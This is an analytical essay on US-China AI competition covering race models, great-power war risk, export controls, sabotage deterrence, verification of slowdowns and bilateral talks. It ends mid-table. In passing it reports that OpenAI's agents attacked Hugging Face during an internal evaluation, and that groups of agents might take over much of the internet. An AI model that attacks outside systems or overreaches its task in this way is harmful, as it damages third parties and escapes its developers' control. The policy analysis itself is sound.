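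History offers better evidence about states. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades to gain a military advantage. Pathogens escaped from its facilities and killed dozens of people. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. These examples show that states in a bitter rivalry will accept serious risks to their own people. But both examples concern weapons, which are useful because they are destructive. States may accept less risk with a technology that they want mainly for economic growth.

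For AI itself, most of the evidence is about arguments people have made against safety rules. *How Silicon Valley Sold Washington an AI Race*, from the news site Transformer, gathers many examples. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before their release. The article reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His adviser David Sacks later defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's R1 model.

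Lobbyists clearly find China a useful argument, but that doesn't prove the argument changed the outcome. R1 came out on the day Trump revoked the order, so it can hardly have been his reason. Some of the companies that warned about China would have opposed the rules anyway because of their cost. The article also comes from the critics' side, since its author is writing a paper on the race story with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of that story's best-known opponents.

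Evidence from inside the companies is even scarcer. Chinese developers' comments about testing less come closest to an admission, but they blame a shortage of chips, which is more a result of the rivalry than a sign that they fear losing. Chinese companies also publish fewer safety results than their leading American competitors. This fits the 2013 model, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as the lack of any Chinese rule that requires publication. An internal record showing that a company dropped a planned safety measure because a rival was about to release something would be convincing, but no such record seems to be public for the US-China rivalry.

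Competitors also sometimes ask for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. This is consistent with the model if they all now see the risks as higher. But they can support a slowdown in public without giving up much, and Amodei has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first.

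### War as a risk factor

Toby Ord distinguishes between existential risks and existential risk factors. A risk is a way in which a catastrophe could happen, such as an engineered pandemic. A risk factor makes catastrophes more likely in general, much as smoking makes several diseases more likely. Its size is the difference between the current chance of an existential catastrophe and the chance if the factor were as low as possible. If the chance were 10% at the current level of international tension and 7% at the lowest possible level, tension would account for three percentage points.

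*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) describes three ways rivalry can make a catastrophe more likely. First, tension can undermine cooperation or encourage dangerous competition, such as corner-cutting in AI, without any fighting. Second, a war can cause a catastrophe directly. Third, a war can combine with another danger, for example if a losing side releases a biological weapon.

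In *Great power conflict*, a later profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about 30%. He counts any war that kills at least 1,000 soldiers in a year and has the United States, China, Russia or India on each side. He considers a third world war much less likely.

Clare notes that there have been about two general wars per century over the past 500 years, or a chance of about 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one between 2023 and 2100 would be 1 − 0.98⁷⁷, or about 80%. But there has been none since 1945, and if the rate were still 2%, the chance of going 80 years without one would be only 20%. Clare therefore thinks the danger has probably fallen, perhaps because of nuclear deterrence, trade or democracy. An adjusted rate gives a 45% chance by 2100. He converts this to 22% by 2050, although a constant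 yearly risk would give about 19%.

Clare then compares the result with forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In 2023 its users gave a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050 and a 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035. In a survey of experts, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a war between the two countries within 20 years. Clare gives this survey little weight because its report does not name the experts or define war.

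These numbers are less consistent than they look. The historical rate counts only extremely bloody wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers, while the 30% forecast includes much smaller wars, which should be more common. The forecasts are also more than three years old and predate most of the AI developments that might change them. Clare considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades, which is a fairer summary than any single figure.

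The severity of such a war is even harder to estimate. Among the 95 wars in a standard database that begins in 1816, the median number of battle deaths is 8,000, but the average is 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a curve to these wars. If the curve still holds for wars far larger than any in the data, each new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With 50 wars in a century, the chance of human extinction would be about 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high because leaders would have strong reasons to stop fighting well before everyone died.

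For a lower estimate, Clare adds up specific dangers. 80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next century, and he attributes half of it to great-power war. He assumes that biological weapons, AI, conventional fighting and future weapons each add about the same amount, for a total of 0.025%. His range for an extinction-level war is then 0.025% to 1%. He doubles both ends to allow for wars that do lasting damage without killing everyone, and arrives at 0.05% to 2%. He acknowledges that several of the inputs are guesses.

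The estimate leaves out how tension affects other risks in peacetime, and that effect may be larger. Ord puts the risk from AGI at 10%. If a calmer relationship between the United States and China would cut that risk by a fifth, it would remove two percentage points, as much as the top of Clare's range for war. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does should worry more about war than about the effect of tension on AI risk.

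### How AI could lead to war

AI could make one side fear how powerful the other will soon become. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a rising power may honestly offer a fair deal today, but nobody can guarantee that it will keep the deal once it is stronger. Advanced AI could make such a shift in power much faster and larger. A country that expected its rival to gain overwhelming power next year might prefer to attack this year, even if it had no other reason to fight. 80,000 Hours points out that a narrower AI ability, such as tracking or disabling the other side's nuclear weapons, could have the same effect.

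People who want to race usually argue that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others. If Chinese leaders come to believe this too, the same belief will give them a reason to stop the United States by any available means, including sabotage or an attack on its data centres. The more decisive they expect the lead to be, the more dangerous it is for the United States to appear close to it. This fear could cause a war even if a decisive lead is impossible. For now, Chinese official documents treat AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon, which makes this fear less likely in Beijing.

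Specialists disagree about which stage is the most dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the speed of the race itself. It also considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. The uncertain period matters because governments would have to guess how advanced a rival's secret systems were, and an overestimate could lead to war as easily as an accurate estimate.

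Taiwan is the most obvious place for a war to start. In June 2023 Metaculus users gave a 68% chance that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people by 2050. The dispute is far older than modern AI. China regards it as a question of territorial integrity, and the United States believes its reputation for defending partners is at stake. AI makes the island more valuable because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with only one winner increases the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

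The effect of Taiwan's chip factories is less certain than this suggests. A government might fight to keep them out of its rival's hands, but a war could easily destroy them and leave both sides without their output, which is a reason for caution. American export controls weaken that reason for China, because a country that can't buy the best chips loses less if the factories are destroyed. China's growing ability to make its own chips has the same effect. Neither development will necessarily cause a war, since the political stakes in Taiwan are much larger than the trade in chips.

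AI could also speed up military decisions so much that people don't have time to correct mistakes. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance pilot took a wrong turn near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Both sides sent up fighters, and the American ones carried nuclear weapons. The pilot realised his error and turned back before the fighters met. The incident ended safely partly because there was time to notice the mistake.

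Armed forces that fear a faster opponent may give AI systems more control over sensors, targeting or even nuclear command. Those systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike the ones they were trained for, which would probably include a real crisis. This could happen without superintelligence or a decisive lead, as long as AI is good enough that generals rely on it but not reliable enough to justify doing so, and it may therefore be the most pressing of these dangers. It also combines both routes from rivalry to catastrophe, because an army that deploys an untested system to keep up is cutting corners.

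### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers think that calling AI development a "race" adds to the danger. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They worried that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued to a foreign policy audience that the idea of an "AI arms race" misrepresents the risks and adds new ones.

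Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in 2025. As Transformer reports, he calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This could happen if American leaders say they are in a race and act accordingly, Chinese leaders conclude from this that they must compete, and their response then seems to prove the Americans right.

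The story of an AI race with China has been useful to the people who tell it. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support its requests, including one for looser copyright rules. But people can benefit from a claim that is true, so their motives don't settle whether there is a race.

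The usual reply is that the competition is real, whether or not anyone calls it a race. Even critics of the race narrative, such as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, accepted in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambition to lead the world in AI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also describes the competition as real, though he doubts that it has a finish line or a permanent winner. The timing supports the reply too, because American alarm about a race began in 2017 as a reaction to the State Council's publication of its AI plan.

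Fudenberg and Koh's model helps show when each side would be right. Competitors will race if the risk of a disaster is low compared with the profits, and they have good reason to hold back if it is high. How people describe the situation can change the outcome only in the middle range, where racing and restraint are both stable and each competitor is trying to guess what the others will do. The two countries may well be in that range, but nobody has shown that they are.

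American officials and executives have talked about an AI race with China for nearly a decade, but so far this talk has not created a race in China. The public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI is still weak. Critics who call the race a fiction rely on the weakness of this evidence, so they can't also claim that the talk has already created a Chinese race. They may still be right that it will create one later.

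Talk of a race may have had smaller effects. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House declared a race for global dominance in the opening line of its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but the speaker was in a position to know, and the same thing happens in Washington, where opponents of regulation cite Chinese ambitions.

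Beijing seems to have reacted more to American actions than to American rhetoric. For example, the push for self-reliance in its latest five-year plan came after the main American chip controls. But those controls were partly the work of officials who feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If the idea of a race has made a real one more likely, it has probably done so mainly through policies like these.

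## Should the United States keep its lead, slow down together with China, or try both?

American authors who take catastrophic AI risk seriously disagree about what the United States should do with its lead of several months over China. Some want to lengthen the lead, others want both countries to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive wants both at once. Much of the argument is about export controls, which are US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The United States could use them to hold China back or to get it to accept an agreement.

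### The case for a longer lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to automate AI research, which could produce superintelligence about a year later. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so a Chinese government that got it first could impose its will on everyone else. He concluded that American companies must guard their research against theft and that the US government would eventually have to run AGI development itself.

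Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would give a country time to make its AI safe. A country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety, while one only two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous stage. He would offer China a share of the benefits, but only once it was clear that the United States would win.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents a newer version of the case, with four main premises:

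1. The country that builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use, and the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression and military power.
2. In a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models with too few precautions, and governments would be afraid to regulate.
3. Chinese developers have excellent researchers but too few chips. They stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.
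4. The United States can close off these routes.

Anthropic concludes that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

The second premise agrees with the 2013 race model, in which a leader that is far ahead can take full precautions without losing its lead. The others are more open to challenge. Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, so it would profit from the policies it recommends. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma because he thinks the company states beliefs with unfounded confidence and disregards contrary evidence. At least one of the paper's observations soon looked wrong. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open source, but in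 July Moonshot released its best model as open weights and Alibaba promised to do the same.

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists and will have to cooperate in the long run. But he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up, has a poor record on arms control and would use talks about safety to get American technology. He sees three options. Washington could relax its controls and hope that China keeps its promises, or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. He prefers the third, "maximum pressure", which means closing every gap in the controls while holding a dialogue confined to safety. He expects this to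 extend America's lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and expects that China would then feel threatened enough by American AI to accept limits on its own in return for limits on America's.

The history of nuclear diplomacy only partly supports McGuire. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, when the Americans had several times as many warheads. But in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control and went on to build its own bombs. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. A country far behind may want an agreement that restrains its rival, or it may refuse to negotiate until it is stronger.

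The promised length of the lead is also doubtful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation wins back about half of it. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth about 3.25 months:

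lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

If the United States stopped all distillation and nothing else changed, its lead would therefore be about 13 months, just inside Anthropic's range. McGuire says China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If Chinese developers had to rely on that alone and could copy nothing, the Americans would have 50 times as much computing power and a lead of about 18 months. A lead of 24 months would require about 170 times as much. The formula is rough, and IFP had little evidence on distillation. The lead could also grow faster than the formula implies if AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic expects. Without that effect, a lead of 12 months looks achievable, but not one of 24.

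### Have leaders used their time for safety?

A longer lead helps prevent a catastrophe only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. With its help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. The American lead gave defenders time to do this before a comparable open-weight model could appear.

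ChinaTalk adds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush to release theirs. But a company can use a model in-house to build the next one faster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, even though OpenAI was well ahead of every Chinese developer and its lead gave it time to prevent the attack.

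Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that supporting export controls and fearing a race "aren't really opposed", because he worried about a race between two equally matched countries. Even a two-year lead over China would leave American companies racing one another, and only the government or the companies acting together could slow that race. The government has so far declined, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Donald Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins" in answer to a proposed slowdown in September 2026.

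The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. Outsiders can't easily weigh these sacrifices against the acceleration.

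The fear of losing to China is a poor reason to avoid ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a country with about ten times its rival's computing power can adopt such rules without losing its lead. By the formula above, using a tenth of American computing power for safety work would shrink the lead by about two weeks, and using half would shrink it by a little over three months. Rules can also cause delays unrelated to computing power, but the United States could do much more testing than it does now and still be ahead.

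### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a country tried to build an AI that could dominate its rivals, those rivals would sabotage the project. Large AI projects need huge data centres and power supplies, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. Because each country knows its own attempt would provoke sabotage, it has reason not to make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

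The sabotage would start quietly and escalate if it failed. A country might first spy on its rival's project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. It could then openly attack power stations or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat of sabotage already exists and want to make it less likely to lead to war. They suggest that countries make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to be reassured. They also want to keep AI chips away from terrorists and to make more chips in the United States.

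Critics doubt that the threat would work as a deterrent. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government may not be able to tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. It might miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed no new data centre, or attack a harmless project by mistake. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that countries would need a clearer limit, set earlier in development, because by the time a project looks dangerous it may be too late to stop it. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence has often worked without precise limits.

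Nuclear deterrence also has an advantage over MAIM, because a country can retaliate even after a nuclear attack it didn't see coming, while sabotage has to stop an AI project before it succeeds. A company with copies of its model in several places might lose only a few weeks to sabotage, and its project would then continue with the two countries in open conflict.

The threat also depends on both governments expecting AGI to be decisive, and Chinese official documents show little sign that Beijing does.

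### The case for slowing down together

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence show that the race would defeat its own purpose. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country, and that governments know this. A rival about to lose would then have good reason to attack first. Each side would also take less care, so the winner might lose control of what it had built. If the winner kept control, a few people in its government would have enough power to end democracy at home.

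They describe the situation as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The difference lies in how a country ranks the possible outcomes. The numbers below are only an illustration of how a country in a trust dilemma might value them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half, so anything that makes the rival's restraint more believable can end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the 3 and the 4 in the first column would change places, and the country would do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

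Aschenbrenner disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. He thinks it is, because he considers the best outcome to be an American victory with enough time for safety. Katzke and Futerman think that a country that races alone still faces a desperate rival and an AI system it may not be able to control. An official who is confident that American companies can control superintelligence will side with Aschenbrenner, so the choice between the two strategies depends heavily on how hard superintelligence is to control.

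Trust also depends on checking that the other side keeps its word. McGuire calls any agreement that China would sign today "impossible to verify", but researchers have proposed ways to verify one. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, describes a system with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm how they had trained it. Governments would track sales of AI chips to prevent secret stockpiles.

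Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If 1% of a country's chips were working on a forbidden model and inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But this works only for chips they know about. Anthropic mentions a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Inspectors would therefore start with incomplete records. The limits would also have to become stricter over time, as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

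### Could the United States slow down alone?

The usual worry about a one-sided American slowdown is that China would carry on and overtake. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a LessWrong explainer by josefely (2026), uses game theory to argue that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis is more optimistic because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They distil American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

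If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. If American companies instead used less computing power, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

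The argument has limits, because delaying a release does not slow the company's own progress or prevent accidents during internal testing. It also depends on how well American companies can stop copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although developers can still see the steps a model takes when it writes software. If the defences hold, Chinese developers will depend less on American releases, so an American slowdown will hold them back less. But they will also start further behind, and the United States will have more time to spare.

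### Pacing with export controls, and Beijing's answer

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combines a slowdown with pressure on China. He wants to slow down because AI is starting to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what badly behaved agents can do together. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can now learn a great deal from models, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

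Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, so he would restrict what China can buy and copy in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, keeps this position, rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes American legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

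Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown on its terms could protect its position. This is a good argument for having legislators set the limits, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

Beijing objected to the terms almost immediately. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. The state newspaper Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed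 out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute thought that a company that describes AI as decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

No one denies in these remarks that AI is dangerous. The commerce ministry handles trade, so its focus on the chips is to be expected, and Xi Jinping had called for human control of AI in July. But Xiang identified a real difficulty, which is that to Beijing, Amodei's plan looks like an offer to slow down while staying behind, with no relief from the controls in return.

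Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept this point. They think China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI industry unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. McGuire would also apply pressure, but he would keep export controls out of the talks. China would face the same controls whether or not it cooperated, so it would sign only if it valued limits on American AI highly enough. A conditional threat gives China a clearer reason to agree, but it requires the United States to lift or suspend controls if China agrees, which McGuire and Anthropic oppose.

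### How the export controls work

Supporters of the controls concentrate on chips because they are easier to restrict than knowledge. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The Cairo Review traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by regulating computing power. The rules have changed repeatedly since the Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022:

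| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data, and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China the A800, which exchanged data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Dropped the data-exchange test and limited processing power instead | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-speed memory and more equipment | China struggled to make such memory in quantity |
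| January 2025 | Extended licensing to most of the world and to the weights of closed frontier models (the AI Diffusion Rule) | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April to August 2025 | Blocked the H20, then allowed it again for a share of the revenue | Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions | By late May Nvidia had delivered none |
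| November 2026 | Required licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | China threatened countermeasures |

The H200 decision divided Washington. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department nevertheless approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, on condition that the chips pass through the United States for testing and that the US government take a share of the revenue. It explains that these conditions raised fears in China of tampering and "backdoors", and that accepting them could look like recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. Trump said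 that China wanted to develop its own chips and so had not bought the H200s.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting chips remotely, because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way in Southeast Asia. The new rule requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent is in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later takes on such a customer.

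The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. Roughly 750 H100s or H200s therefore reach the limit, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. In May, Washington had approved individual Chinese companies to buy 100 times as many. A government with one settled strategy probably would not adopt both policies within six months.

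Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume that the rule covers them. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the effect will depend on how many they approve. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, which gives companies an incentive to misdescribe what they are training.

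The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. That control had covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. A month earlier, China had proposed a licence for exporting the weights of its own frontier models, also using 10²⁶ calculations as one of the thresholds. China may soon do more to restrict the export of dangerous models than the United States, which now does more to restrict the chips used to train them.

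### Do the controls slow Chinese training?

American chip restrictions almost certainly make it harder for Chinese AI companies to keep up. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying American chips "huge, really huge", and Chinese executives have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness. Z.ai reportedly delayed its next models when the rules on renting chips became stricter. A chip shortage can also hurt a company without lowering its models' test scores, because the company needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models.

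The controls' effect on the lag is much less clear. On Epoch's index, the lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about eight in December 2025, while the controls were in force. China might have got closer still without them, and its developers were also using stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips. But the record does not support the idea that the controls had already widened the US lead, and the predictions of an 18- or 24-month lead depend on Washington closing gaps in the controls that it has failed to close for four years.

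The controls may also reduce safety, if Chinese developers are right that a shortage of computing power makes them test less. Other countries would bear some of that risk.

### Do they speed up self-reliance?

Anthropic argues that US export controls don't push China to build its own chip industry, because Beijing began subsidising that industry years before the controls. It cites an analysis that projects Huawei will produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Fudan University's analysis gives a more favourable account of China's chip industry. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 can run on Huawei's chips.

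Both can be right, because market share is a poor measure of how much computing power a country has. If Chinese firms supply 40 chips out of 100 and foreign firms then sell 20 fewer, the Chinese share rises to 50% even though Chinese firms supply no more chips than before. Huawei can also produce more every year and still fall further behind Nvidia.

Even so, the controls have probably strengthened China's determination to become self-reliant. Its new five-year plan puts much more weight on self-reliance than the previous one, and its reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that it now distrusts American chips even when it can get them. How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, China will probably still be short of chips, and the controls will have done what their supporters wanted. If it takes another 15 years, the United States may have given up its influence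 over China's chip supply before needing it.

### Do they spoil talks?

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. McGuire writes that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Fudan University's analysis describes the same meeting as in-depth, professional and constructive. McGuire worked on this policy at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he also favours the export controls.

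The November rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had threatened countermeasures earlier that week, yet the Chinese account of the meeting promised closer cooperation on AI. New controls therefore do not automatically end talks. However, promising to cooperate requires very little of Beijing, far less than limiting its most advanced models would. Fudan University's analysis calls chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity in talks about AI, which suggests that an agreement to limit those models would be difficult while chips are excluded from the negotiations.

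### Findings that would favour one strategy over another

The November rule will soon test the case for maximum pressure. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If McGuire and Anthropic are right, the lag should grow well beyond nine months over the following year or two. If it stays near seven months even though renting and distillation have become much harder, the controls will have done diplomatic harm and gained the United States little extra time.

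A longer lead would support their strategy only if American companies used the extra time for safety. The evaluators that Anthropic has begun to admit could report whether a company postponed a training run, or kept a new model out of internal use, because its tests were unfinished. If the lead grew to a year and companies used all of it to build more powerful models, Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead provides time for safety would fail.

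A one-sided slowdown would look much safer if Chinese releases also came later whenever American companies delayed theirs. If Chinese developers kept up their speed and began to catch up, the United States would need an agreement before it slowed down much further. A practical trial of how to verify such an agreement would be more useful than another theoretical paper. Engineers could hide a training run in a real data centre and see whether inspectors found it. If inspectors repeatedly found hidden runs, that would weaken McGuire's main objection to an early agreement. If they kept missing them, Katzke and Futerman's solution would lack the trust it requires.

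The United States could also ask China privately whether it would accept limits on its largest training runs in exchange for limits on American ones and some access to chips. A serious counter-offer would support Goldstein and Salib's conditional threat over permanent pressure, while McGuire's position would be stronger if China refused any terms. Evidence that Chinese leaders had come to see AGI as decisive would be more worrying than either response, because it would make sabotage more likely.

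## What have talks between the two sides achieved?

Talks between the United States and China have produced two agreements that both governments confirm. In 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. No published agreement limits the models that either country's companies may build. Experts in unofficial talks have asked for much more in non-binding statements.

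### Unofficial talks

The boldest statements have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on what governments and companies should do. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the series with partners such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang took part from the start, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton attended the Shanghai meeting in 2025.

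| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
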